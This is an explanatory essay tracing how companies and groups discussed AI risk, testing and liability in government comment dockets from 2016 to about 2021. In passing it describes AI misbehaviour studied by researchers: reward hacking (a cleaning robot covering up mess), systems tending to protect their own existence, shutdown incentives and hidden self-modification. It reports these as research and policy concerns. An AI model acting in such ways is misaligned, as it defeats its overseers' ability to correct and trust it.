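# How industry positions on AI risk shifted in public comment dockets, 2016 to 2026

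## Comment dockets and what they can show

Governments often ask for public comments before deciding what to do about artificial intelligence (AI). An agency publishes questions and a deadline. Companies, trade associations, universities, campaign groups and private citizens send answers, which the agency usually posts online. A docket is the public file of one such proceeding, containing the agency's questions and the comments it received. The White House made its first general request for comments on AI in June 2016. Over the next ten years, US agencies and the European Commission issued dozens more, and some companies responded many times.

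Dockets are a useful record of how the AI industry's stated views on risk have changed. A comment usually has a date and a named author, and it is addressed to officials who might act on it. If a company commented in both 2016 and 2025, a reader can compare the two texts directly, which is harder to do with most speeches and interviews. The drawback is that companies write comments to get policies they want.

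### Rules, requests and consultations

How much a comment can achieve depends on the kind of proceeding. Commenters have the strongest legal position when a US agency proposes a rule, which is a binding requirement issued under powers granted by Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, updated in July 2026, describes the steps. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment. It must review the comments. If it goes ahead, it publishes the final rule with its responses to the comments and a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. People harmed by the rule can usually challenge it in court, and a judge can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily.

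The duty to respond came from the courts. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), the statute that governs rulemaking, requires only "consideration of the relevant matter presented". *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin 2025) traces how judges built on that phrase. By the 1970s they were holding that an agency had not reasoned properly if it left an important objection unanswered. In 2015, the Supreme Court wrote in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". A company that raises a serious objection to a proposed rule can therefore expect a reply, or can use the lack of one as an argument in court.

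In a request for information (RFI), an agency asks for views without proposing anything. *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018), a set of recommendations from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes RFIs from "advance notices of proposed rulemaking". Agencies generally use an RFI when they haven't decided whether to act, and an advance notice when they have tentative options and want help choosing. ACUS advises agencies to review the responses to an RFI and, if a proposed rule follows, to explain how the responses shaped it. Agencies don't have to follow this advice, and many RFIs on AI have led to a report or a strategy but no rule. In the notice for the largest of them, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the government promised to take comments "into consideration"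 and required every respondent to let it reuse their text without attribution.

Some agencies call a request for information a "request for comment." The US National Transportation Safety Board distinguishes the two in its *Congressional and Regulatory Correspondence*, using "request for comments" for matters outside rulemaking and "request for information" for questions about whether to make or change a rule. The agencies that ask about AI have not followed that distinction, and it makes no difference to the answers.

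Most of the large US dockets on AI are requests of this sort. An exception is the Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training and testing. Agencies also invite comments on draft guidance, such as memoranda on AI. The Congressional Research Service says agencies may issue guidance without notice and comment, so the Administrative Procedure Act does not require them to respond to those comments.

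European consultations work differently, because the European Commission drafts the EU's legislation and consults before it does so. It has a treaty duty to consult citizens and representative associations, as the European Court of Auditors noted in a 2019 review of its consultations. The Commission's staff manual, *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), describes the standard instrument, a "call for evidence", as a document describing the planned initiative and, for initiatives that need one, a questionnaire, both posted on the Have Your Say website. The Polish government's guide for participants on Gov.pl mentions a 12-week consultation period and adds that the Commission publishes the answers, with or without the respondent's name.

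Companies tend to fill in the Commission's questionnaire and also upload a position paper that makes the argument in their own words. The multiple-choice answers are easy to summarize as percentages, but the Commission wrote the options, and a company may have picked the least bad one. The position papers are therefore more useful for a history of what companies thought.

The European Commission does not reply individually to people who respond to its consultations. Its rules call for a factual summary within eight weeks of the consultation, according to a Euronews commentary (2026), which argues that the Commission should also respond clearly to the most common arguments. For one consultation summarized in 2018, the Commission received 626 responses and accepted 596. It stated in the summary that it was neither judging their validity nor giving its own position. The Court of Auditors found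 the feedback to respondents insufficient. The rules are now being revised, and the digital-rights network EDRi writes in *Safeguarding democratic lawmaking* that it fears the Commission will loosen them. The environmental law group ClientEarth, in its *Reply to the call for evidence on Better Regulation* (2026), cites a European Ombudsman recommendation on whether the Commission followed the rules for proposals it considered urgent.

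### Who does the asking

Four US bodies account for most of the relevant dockets. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, issued the 2016 request and *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which was meant to inform a national AI strategy. The NITRD NCO, a small office that coordinates federal computing research, collects the responses to some requests. It collected them for its *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) and again in 2025.

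Two more agencies are part of the Commerce Department. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the president's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy, and it usually produces reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on measurement and technical standards. It gathered views on standards in 2019 through its request *Artificial Intelligence Standards*, which followed an executive order that February. In January 2023 it published an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process organisations can use to manage the risks of AI systems.

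The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, tells federal agencies how they may buy and use AI. One of its divisions reviews other agencies' significant rules before publication.

None of the four agencies licenses AI models or fines the companies that make them. OMB can give orders, but only to other agencies. This affects how to read the comments, because a developer that told NTIA it welcomed outside audits took on no duty to have one. Agreement carried less risk in such a docket than it would have in response to a proposed rule.

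### Three questions

The dockets cover everything from chip exports to school curricula. Three questions pick out what they reveal about risk.

One question to ask about a comment is which catastrophic risks the commenter acknowledged. Catastrophic risk means the chance of very large harm from AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The term excludes other serious harms, such as biased hiring tools, privacy breaches and lost jobs. A company that wrote at length about fairness and never mentioned weapons has chosen not to raise catastrophic risk, but it has not denied it.

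Comment dockets can show who a commenter said should test AI systems. Evaluation means testing a model for capabilities, failures or dangers, and the developer, a hired outsider or a government laboratory can do it. An audit is a narrower check by an independent party of whether a system or company meets a stated standard. A company can therefore praise evaluation throughout its comment and still oppose audits, on the ground that no agreed standard exists to audit against. It can also support either one only on the condition that it stays voluntary.

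The third and most technical question is who should be liable for harm, meaning who should have a legal duty to compensate for it.

### One refused loan, three payers

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company and uses it to decide on mortgages. The software company is the developer because it trained the model, and the bank is the deployer because it puts the model to use. A firm that builds a model and runs it in its own business is both. The model misreads the income of self-employed people and turns down a woman who meets the bank's criteria, and she loses a $15,000 deposit on a house. Both firms were reasonably careful. The developer ran the tests a competent developer would run, and the bank tried the model on old loan files before switching it on, but neither noticed the error.

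Under fault-based liability, the woman has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Everyone took reasonable care, so she bears the $15,000 loss herself. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to prove carelessness. If producers are strictly liable for defective products, the developer pays if she shows that the model was defective and that the defect caused her loss. If operators of AI systems are strictly liable for the harm those systems cause, the bank pays even if it took reasonable care.

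Small changes to the facts would change who pays. If the bank had skipped its trial on old files, it would probably have been liable under the fault-based rule. Whichever firm pays the customer may recover the money from the other if their contract provides for it. The customer would also have trouble claiming under real product liability law, which in many places covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss. The example still shows why developers and deployers have reason to disagree, since each gains from rules that hold the other liable.

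Under preemption, a federal law or policy displaces state law on the same subject. Suppose the woman's state has adopted strict liability for developers, and Congress then passes a law allowing only fault-based claims nationwide. The $15,000 shifts from the developer back to her, although nobody has behaved differently. So a commenter who asks for one national standard in place of fifty state ones may be taking a position on who pays, even without mentioning liability.

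### The main dockets

The table lists the broad US requests, in which an agency asked about AI policy in general or about standards and accountability across the whole field. The 2016 total comes from OSTP (2016), the April 2023 total from NTIA (2023), and the 2025 total from the NITRD NCO page that holds the responses. A dash marks a docket without a confirmed total.

| Opened | Agency | What it asked | Responses |
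|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | OSTP | Eleven topics, among them law and governance, safety and control, and research gaps | 161 |
| September 2018 | NITRD NCO | Whether to revise the national AI research plan, and how | — |
| 2019 | NIST | The state of technical standards for AI and the need for more | — |
| April 2023 | NTIA | What policies would support audits, assessments and certifications of AI systems | about 1,447 |
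| May 2023 | OSTP | What a national AI strategy should contain | — |
| February 2025 | OSTP, with the NITRD NCO | What the government should put in its AI Action Plan | 10,068 |

Narrower dockets ran alongside these. US agencies asked about federal purchasing of AI, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and reporting duties for developers. Since mid-2025 they have also asked about state AI laws, AI agents and regulations that hold AI back. The Commission opened its own series in February 2020 with a consultation on a white paper about AI. It then consulted on liability in 2021 and on general-purpose models from 2024.

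The rise from 161 to 10,068 submissions is weak evidence about industry. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets related to AI, then excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, 8,327 of them written by individuals. Organised campaigns also increase the totals. Tran and colleagues reproduce two almost identical comments, one from a skilled artist and one from the owner of a small animation business, both protesting against special treatment for AI companies in copyright law. Official totals also depend on which submissions are removed. The NITRD NCO took out duplicates and off-topic submissions to reach 10,068. After all their filtering, Tran and colleagues had 2,664 comments left, and businesses were the largest group.

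### Limits of the record

A comment shows what a company wanted officials to believe it thought. The text alone rarely shows whether its staff believed the same thing. Statements that go against the company's interest deserve more trust than statements that serve it, but even these can mislead. A large developer that asks for costly mandatory testing may be afraid of its own models, or it may want the tests because smaller rivals could not afford them.

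Agencies' questions also shape the answers, and those questions changed considerably. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) asked directly about "the safety and control issues for AI". NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked how outsiders could get reliable evidence that AI systems are safe and lawful. The February 2025 notice aimed to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, and described the previous administration's AI order as having hampered them in this way. Its suggested topics still included risks and safety standards, but not liability. A company that sounded worried in 2023 and unconcerned in 2025 may have changed its mind, or it may have been answering a different question. Clearer evidence comes from what companies raised without being asked, and from what the same company told different agencies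 about the same point.

Silence on a topic is even weaker evidence of a respondent's position. In 2016, OSTP would not consider responses over 2,000 words and told people they could skip topics. The first response in its published file, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came from Chris Nicholson of the company Skymind. He addressed topics 1, 2, 4 and 10 but not topic 3, safety and control, which doesn't show that he thought AI was safe. The 2025 limit of 15 pages left more room, so an omission there is somewhat stronger evidence.

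Trade associations raise a different difficulty because their members have different interests. The US Chamber of Commerce speaks for banks and manufacturers as well as software firms, and the technology associations BSA, ITI and SIIA include companies that build models and companies that mainly buy them. Builders and buyers want opposite things on liability, as the refused loan suggests. An association has to find wording that all its members can accept, so its comment may be vaguer than anything a single member would have written, and the vagueness may hide a disagreement.

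The commenters also change from one docket to the next. OpenAI was barely six months old when OSTP opened its 2016 docket, and Anthropic was founded in 2021. If catastrophe comes up more often in the 2023 comments than in those from 2016, one possible reason is that companies founded by people worried about it had started to comment. Comparing whole dockets mixes this effect with real changes of mind. Following one company over time separates the two but leaves out everyone who commented only once. There is also a bias in who hears about a docket. ACUS warns that a request in the Federal Register may reach only those already likely to take part.

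A public docket may not include every comment submitted. Tran and colleagues needed freedom of information requests to get 146 comments that agencies had not made public. Dockets also leave out what companies said elsewhere, which is a far larger gap. The same researchers judge that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. Levin, summarising earlier work by Jonathan Weinberg, adds that writing a rule involves many consultations closed to the general public, and that officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants even when anyone can comment. US lobbying disclosures list the sums spent and the bills and issues discussed, but not what the lobbyists argued.

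## 2016: Responses to the first White House request on AI

OSTP published its request on June 27, 2016 and accepted responses until July 22. Four of the eleven topics, including safety and control, came from public workshops already under way that year. Most of the others dealt with research, training, data sets and prizes. OSTP did not ask who should test AI systems or who should pay when they cause harm. Liability fits under the topic of law and governance, but any commenter who raised either subject did so without being asked about it specifically.

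The 161 responses came from individuals, academics, nonprofit organisations and industry, according to Felten and Lyons (2016), the OSTP officials who announced them. The responses from individuals were often brief. One read only "Use Clarke's three laws!" and two reminded officials of the film *Terminator*. The total slightly overstates the number of respondents because X, the Alphabet laboratory once called Google X, appears twice in OSTP's published file with almost identical text.

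### Safety as engineering

Commenters who wanted to discuss safety had a new paper to cite. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Olah both worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. The paper covers five problems that can lead a machine-learning system to cause accidents. A cleaning robot can illustrate all of them:

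- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** The owner can't inspect every room, so the robot has to behave well with only occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out new methods, the robot must not try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
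- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned its job in offices and now has to work safely in a factory.

None of these failures requires a machine that is conscious or smarter than a person, so a company could admit that its products might go wrong without endorsing the idea of machines taking over. X called the five "the right technical challenges for innovators to keep in mind". Google's Andrew Kim took the same approach. He conceded that "errors will emerge" and wanted solutions "grounded in rigorous engineering research". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, reprinted the passage in its selection of responses, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

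The paper also appealed to groups with larger worries about AI, so people who disagreed about superintelligence could still agree on what to study next. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on humanity's long-term future, cited it on scalable oversight. MIRI recommended it for near-future systems and thought the same research would probably apply to more advanced ones.

The paper was narrower as a guide to policy because its five problems all concern accidents and exclude deliberate misuse of AI. Kim proposed giving better tools to "the creators of these systems", which relies on developers to find and fix their own errors.

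Microsoft's response was more detailed. David Heiner, one of the company's lawyers, described work by its researcher Eric Horvitz on systems that fail safely. Designers cannot foresee every way a system might fail, so it needs sensible responses to unexpected failures. It might accept lower performance to reduce risk, monitor itself for anomalies and call in a person, or run several models on the same problem. Heiner acknowledged serious harms, including lost jobs, entrenched bias and advances that "might place great power in the hands of a few". He listed "controllability" among the issues from the White House workshops but did not describe a catastrophe.

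Facebook wrote mainly about its products and AI's economic benefits. It promised "responsible development" and mentioned security and privacy, but it did not mention any way an AI system might fail dangerously.

### Loss of control

Several commenters brought up catastrophe mainly to dismiss it. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of "rogue AI" depend on the idea that machines can become sentient, and that such fears "fundamentally misunderstand what Artificial Intelligence is". The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton accused "tech billionaires, the media, and entertainment companies" of creating hysteria. Emma Peck of Engine, a startup advocacy group, said that speculation about sentient machines should not hold back useful products such as recommendation engines. IBM similarly objected to "fear-mongering" about AI in a 2017 letter to Congress.

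Daniel Castro and Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, asked OSTP to take "an active role in dispelling the prevalent alarmist myths about AI". They named two of these myths, that AI will raise unemployment and that it could "even eradicate the human race". They disputed the first at some length, arguing that when a firm replaces a worker with a cheaper machine, its costs fall, the savings reach people through lower prices or higher wages, and their spending creates jobs elsewhere. They called the second wrong without offering an argument, and said that such myths threatened the technology's acceptance.

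Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another think tank, wanted people to approach doomsday scenarios "with an air of dismissive skepticism". He argued that existing AI handled only narrow tasks, that nobody could quantify the risk of a runaway system, and that officials who talked about an apocalypse would encourage regulation with no basis in costs and benefits. His argument is stronger on timing than on whether the danger is real, because he wrote that it was "not clear" whether a runaway AI was possible, and a risk that nobody can measure could still be large. He also quoted the Future of Life Institute in favour of safety research, and pointed to OpenAI as evidence that the private sector was already thinking about the problem.

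The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers, distinguished between superintelligence and loss of control, whereas the lobby groups had conflated them. It said most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but it treated loss of control as an ordinary engineering hazard. It asked for funding for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

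MIRI expected AI to surpass human reasoning eventually. Its concern was that advanced systems, sentient or not, "may pursue their programmed goals all too well", as Nate Soares wrote. Soares relied on an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argued that when a system optimizes an objective that depends on only some features of the world, it will often push the other features to extreme values. For example, an AI that runs a dam solely to maximize electricity revenue may leave the farms downstream without water. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it finish its task.

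The Chamber and MIRI talked past each other mainly on this point. Day wrote, as reassurance, that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". MIRI could agree with that, since it feared that people would set the wrong parameters and a powerful system would follow them.

Soares said experts disagreed widely about timing, and he did not predict a date himself. He saw this uncertainty as a reason to start work early. He wanted research on specifying goals that match what people intend, on making systems pursue those goals reliably, and on making systems tolerate design mistakes, for example by giving an AI no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown. He answered the objection that such work was premature by pointing out that mathematicians had developed probability theory long before anyone used it to provide guarantees about machine learning.

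Some people at companies shared part of this outlook. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that "over the very long term" AI systems would need to understand users' values and be aligned with them. He suggested public funding so that researchers could address the challenge early. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote more bluntly that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, "has dubious benefits and ominous consequences". OSTP's file lists an affiliation beside each name, which does not establish that Boeing approved the comment. Still, people inside companies were talking about catastrophic risk before the AI boom of the 2020s.

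### Who should check the systems

Microsoft's suggested research topics included "phases of study, testing and reporting" for new capabilities in safety-critical fields. It compared these phases to the clinical trials required by the US Food and Drug Administration. Drug companies must run trials before they can sell a product, and the agency judges the results. Microsoft borrowed only the phased testing. It asked for research into best practices, without saying who would judge the results or whether a company could release a system that failed. It also suggested disclosing failure rates and giving outsiders access to data and algorithms used in public decisions.

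Most discussion of audits was about discrimination. Mark MacCarthy of SIIA, the software trade association, wrote that "a universal audit requirement for all statistical models including AI is too broad". He argued that civil rights law already provided a test, and illustrated it with a 2007 federal study of the credit scores that car insurers use. Protected groups had lower scores and paid more. But the scores predicted risk, and no equally accurate alternative did less harm to those groups, so MacCarthy thought the practice would probably be lawful. He acknowledged that many people would still consider it unfair, and wanted more discussion of when audits made sense.

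The Center for Data Innovation opposed making companies open their software to the public, but accepted that regulators could audit a system once there was evidence of harm. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, went further, quoting civil rights principles under which "independent review and other remedies may be necessary" to make sure a system works fairly.

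Professionals who would have to use AI had their own reason to want outside checks on it. The American College of Radiology suggested combining regulatory oversight with "professional association validation or certification of algorithms" and warned that new legal risks could discourage doctors from adopting AI. A radiologist who relies on someone else's software benefits when a third party vouches for it, and the developer bears much of the cost.

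The Department of Transportation had just hinted that it might require approval of self-driving technology before it reached the road, and Engine argued against approval in advance. Peck replied that many AI systems improve through use, so restricting them could slow the development of safety measures. This argument is plausible for a product whose early mistakes are small and easy to correct, but poor for a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster.

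Two other suggestions resemble later practice more closely. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn a "security mindset" from cybersecurity, where developers spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Although Booz Allen complained about hysteria, it called AI "a grand experiment on all of humanity" and proposed approval mechanisms for AI research like those for research on human subjects. None of these commenters proposed testing a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon.

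### Existing law and liability

The trade groups wanted to rely on existing law, and they said so in very similar language. The Chamber wrote that AI "is well covered by existing laws and regulators", and Engine wrote that it "is well covered by these existing laws". The Chamber defined AI as "the engineering discipline of making machines intelligent", as did the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) used the same definition but changed "engineering" to "technical". Facebook commissioned an estimate that AI would add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion to the world economy over ten years, and both CCIA and the Internet Association, of which Facebook was a member, repeated it. Some of these groups had probably worked from shared talking points, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number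 of independent comments would be.

The Chamber, SIIA, Engine, CCIA, the Internet Association, Microsoft and Facebook did not discuss who should pay for accidents. They preferred existing law, which would have left that question to the courts.

William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a think tank, defended that outcome explicitly. He wrote that it was "too soon to determine which liability rules" should apply, and gave the example of a crash involving a self-driving car. Most states divide damages according to each party's share of the fault, so a carmaker found 30% responsible for a $50,000 crash would owe $15,000. Rinehart expected courts to shift more of the burden to human drivers if driverless cars proved safe, though he could also imagine them assigning a share to manufacturers under product liability law.

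He doubted that product liability was worth its cost. He said the available evidence showed no measurable effect of different liability regimes on how often product accidents occurred, while legal fees consumed a significant part of the money meant for victims. He thought liability could deter AI development and suggested limited liability as one way to make room for experiments. Even if liability does not reduce accidents, it also serves to compensate people who have been hurt. High legal fees are a reason to make claims cheaper, but they do not show that victims should bear the loss.

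Rinehart also proposed a three-part test for new regulation:

1. Regulators document actual consumer harm, to prove a market failure or abuse.
2. They explain why current law is inadequate and show that no alternative would work.
3. They demonstrate that the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

The first step would be hard to reconcile with any rule against catastrophic risk, because regulators would have to wait for the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Hagemann's looser version for the Niskanen Center would have let government act once the prospect of harm became "realistic enough". AAAI wanted to start sooner, with a working group of lawyers, researchers, manufacturers, insurers and consumer advocates to study culpability and draft model laws.

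In 2016, some of the people most worried about AI wanted research funding more than rules for companies. MIRI recommended "against broad regulatory interventions" because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and near-term research could do so much good. Its main policy concern was that developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety, and it wanted governments to encourage them to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute asked for at least 5% of AI funding to go to safety and related research, and for an international agreement on autonomous weapons.

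### The October 2016 report

The White House published its conclusions that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. After five public workshops and the request for information, the report was developed by a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies.

The council took a middle position on superintelligence. In passages that MIRI reprinted, it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", and it said long-term concerns about general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right near- and medium-term policies were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. It said government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term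 capabilities.

That reasoning holds for technical research, since work on reward hacking or oversight is useful for both present and future systems. It is less convincing for measures that matter mainly if the long-term fears are right, such as MIRI's proposal to discourage a race. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price had asked in his response to OSTP for a standing government body to focus on long-term issues, so that short-term concerns would not always displace them.

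The council discussed monitoring AI progress through prediction markets and repeated surveys of experts. It cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. It also collected possible warning signs from researchers, such as a robot that could do the full range of housework as well as a person.

The report included the research problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and cited a MIRI paper on past predictions about AI. MIRI called the report "very promising". The council declined to build policy around superintelligence. This was less than the Center for Data Innovation had asked for, because the council did not call the danger a myth. It wrote that "prudence dictates some attention to the possibility".

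## 2018 to 2021: Trustworthy AI, technical standards and OMB guidance

In October 2016 the White House also published a plan for federal AI research, with seven strategies, including one on safety and security. In September 2018 the NITRD NCO asked the public whether to revise the plan. The NITRD page lists 46 responses, with Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI among the respondents but not Google. NIST then asked the public about technical standards in May 2019. OMB invited comments on draft guidance for regulating private-sector AI in January 2020, and in July 2021 NIST asked what should go into its AI Risk Management Framework.

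"Trustworthy" was the favoured word of these years. NIST (2019) wanted standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems", and Microsoft (2018) proposed making trustworthiness a heading in the research plan, with safety and security under it. Companies wrote mostly about the many ordinary failures that the word covers.

### Bias, opacity and tampering

Microsoft first warned that a model trained on data about society can pick up and amplify society's prejudices. It then raised concerns about opacity, because people need to understand the logic behind decisions that affect their lives. But it warned that openness can backfire, because researchers had found that people who saw a model's inner workings sometimes had too much information to take in and missed its mistakes. Microsoft also raised the risks of malicious use of AI and tampering with training data.

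IBM's *Response to RFI on National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2018) contains a similar list, with an example from medicine. A model may estimate the probability that a skin lesion is melanoma, but the doctor and the patient also need to know the reasons for the estimate. By then, neural networks had hundreds of layers and hundreds of millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and IBM saw a "widening gap of explainability". IBM also said that facial recognition systems already on the market did not work equally well for people of every age, gender and race.

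Google (2019) told NIST that AI needed particular care in fairness, explainability, privacy and security. It said the best defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that attackers alter to make a model err, were not yet reliable enough for use in products. It advised developers, in most cases, not to build systems where such attacks were likely to do significant harm. A company that sells AI has little to gain from this advice, so it probably reflects a real concern.

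Companies also treated public distrust of AI as a risk in itself. IBM wrote that without trust people would not fully adopt AI and might miss its benefits. Microsoft called public concerns valid but feared that governments would respond with rules that held back innovation. Developers may have discussed bias and opacity so willingly partly because these problems could stop a hospital or a bank from buying a product.

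### Larger dangers

Microsoft, Google and IBM did not describe an AI catastrophe in these comments. IBM came closest, repeating an argument that AI would be "as important as nuclear power for national security", and that criminals might one day buy automated versions of hacking operations that at the time required skilled teams. In a passage on "value alignment", it also noted that a system free to choose how to solve a problem may choose an unethical way. This is close to the reward hacking described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but IBM did not consider what would happen if the system were much more capable. Microsoft worried that outsiders could more easily manipulate a system that "can hide its self-modification".

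Google was more direct outside the dockets. Its 2019 white paper, *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, said that some contentious uses of AI would bring "a major and irrevocable shift in the scale of possible harm". One of its examples was a new kind of weapon. The paper said that governments should set the rules for such uses and that leaving them to companies would be undemocratic. The passage is short and leaves the details to a later publication. Google did not repeat the point in its comments to NIST in 2019 or 2021.

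Other commenters asked for more. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, held a summary of the 2018 responses titled *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020). According to the summary, OpenAI wanted the government to prioritize AI safety research and to track "dual use" technology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. EPIC, a privacy group, wanted a requirement to shut down any system that humans could no longer control. AAAI repeated its 2016 proposals for a field of AI safety engineering and for limits on the speed and scale of AI.

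In its comment to NIST, OpenAI (2019) stated its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It defined safety to include assurance that increasingly powerful systems would follow the values of their developers or operators, but did not say what might happen if they didn't. Groups that worried about catastrophe also used the language of the docket. The *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement* (2019), from the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, asked NIST to add a line about keeping AI safe and secure throughout its life cycle. The three groups pointed out that the US government had already endorsed this idea in the OECD's principles.

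The companies' silence about catastrophe in 2019 means little, because NIST had asked about standards. Their silence in 2018 means somewhat more, because the research plan covered both safety and research on general-purpose AI. Microsoft commented on the general-purpose research that year, but asked only that principles such as fairness and reliability guide it. The company did not repeat its 2016 warning that advances in AI might concentrate great power in a few hands.

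### Regulating uses

Over these years the large developers settled on the position that government should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and they would defend it for a long time. They reasoned that no single rule would suit every use. The same kind of image classifier, for example, can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, and a rule strict enough for detecting tumours would be absurd for sorting photographs.

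If the harm from AI depends on how it is used, obligations should increase with the stakes. Google compared a restaurant that uses AI to allocate tables with a parole board that uses it to decide whom to release. The restaurant may not owe an unhappy diner an explanation, since the diner can eat elsewhere, but a prisoner needs a full explanation because prisoners have few ways to contest a mistake.

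Companies also favored relying on the agencies that already supervise each use of AI. Microsoft (2019) observed that laws against predatory home loans still apply to a lender that uses AI, and that medical rules still apply to a doctor who does. It thought existing law could deal with most problems and wanted new guidance only where the law left a gap. In 2018 it had praised the American preference for "ex-post regulation and enforcement", in which the government acts after something goes wrong. Google suggested that NIST define the different kinds of explanation an AI system can give, and that other bodies decide which kind each application needs.

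Voluntary international standards would supply the technical detail. Microsoft argued that conflicting national standards could disrupt growth. Its *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement* (2019) asked NIST to make clearer that writing standards is distinct from making law or policy. Companies disagreed about who should write standards and when. Microsoft wanted the work done in a committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, and told NIST to "avoid becoming a standards-setting organization". IBM (2019) thought technical standards would create "premature barriers to innovation". It asked NIST to convene stakeholders and produce an accountability framework instead, similar to the agency's work on cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. Google wanted NIST to work closely with sector authorities, but Microsoft thought it was too early to spend much on standards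 for particular sectors.

This position works well for lending and medicine, where harm depends on context and a regulator already oversees the field. It works less well when the danger lies in what a model can do for anyone who has it. The automated hacking that IBM described would not take place in a regulated sector, and the people doing it would ignore voluntary standards. In its comment, OpenAI suspected that developers would have to apply many safety techniques while building a system, and it expected "large-scale, multi-purpose AI systems" to spread around the world. If so, a regulator who waited for a particular use would act too late to influence how the system was built. OpenAI did not draw this conclusion, and it asked for international standards rather than mandatory rules.

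### What evaluation meant

Much of what companies offered as evaluation was documentation. Microsoft promoted datasheets, which record a data set's purpose, collection method and limits. Google wanted the government to explore model cards, which describe a model's main features, origins and intended uses in a standard format. IBM had FactSheets and wanted them to cover fairness and robustness as well as accuracy. Such documents help a bank choose a credit model, but they depend on what the developer has looked for and is willing to write down.

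The second form of evaluation was the benchmark, a shared test for comparing models. IBM complained that NIST's face recognition test measured accuracy without adequately addressing fairness. A system can be accurate overall but make errors at a far higher rate for one group than another. If it fails to recognize 5 of the 900 people in one group and 5 of the 100 in another, its overall error rate is only 1%, but the second group's rate is nine times the first's.

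IBM also criticised security testing. Testers usually attacked a model with the best known techniques, while limiting how far they altered each input. Passing showed only that a model resisted known attacks, and researchers often broke new defences before they were formally published. The limit also matched human perception poorly and meant little for malicious software. The first objection applies to any test for dangerous behaviour that checks only the failures its designers have thought of.

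The third form was the process standard, which sets out how an organisation should manage risk. Microsoft recommended one for AI that would cover harm to users and society as well as to the company. An organisation that follows a good process is more likely to notice problems with a model, but it can still release a bad one.

Google suggested safety marks for critical applications, with most companies assessing their own products, as many do for Europe's CE mark on electrical goods. Sector regulators could demand documents and carry out independent checks if concerns arose later, so outsiders would usually have a role only after the product was on sale. Google also said that if a danger was severe and nobody had a reliable way to counter it, the right decision might be not to release the application, though the company would make that decision itself.

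People who depended on other firms' AI again wanted earlier checks. According to NSCAI's summary, the American College of Radiology asked in 2018 for federally mandated or supported processes to ensure that medical algorithms were safe and effective. HealthITNow, a health technology group, proposed third-party certification of the facilities that test AI.

OpenAI's plan for an "AI Safety Testbed" at NIST most closely resembled later testing of frontier models. The testbed would have had a dedicated computing cluster, a small robotics laboratory and a suite of test environments open to everyone, including industry. In one kind of environment, an AI agent had to complete a task in a virtual world full of hazards without causing damage. A factory owner could eventually require a robot's software to pass a standard set of these tests before using the robot. Unlike datasheets, the tests would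 examine how a system behaved. OpenAI mentioned evaluating "increasingly capable systems" but did not propose testing whether they could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

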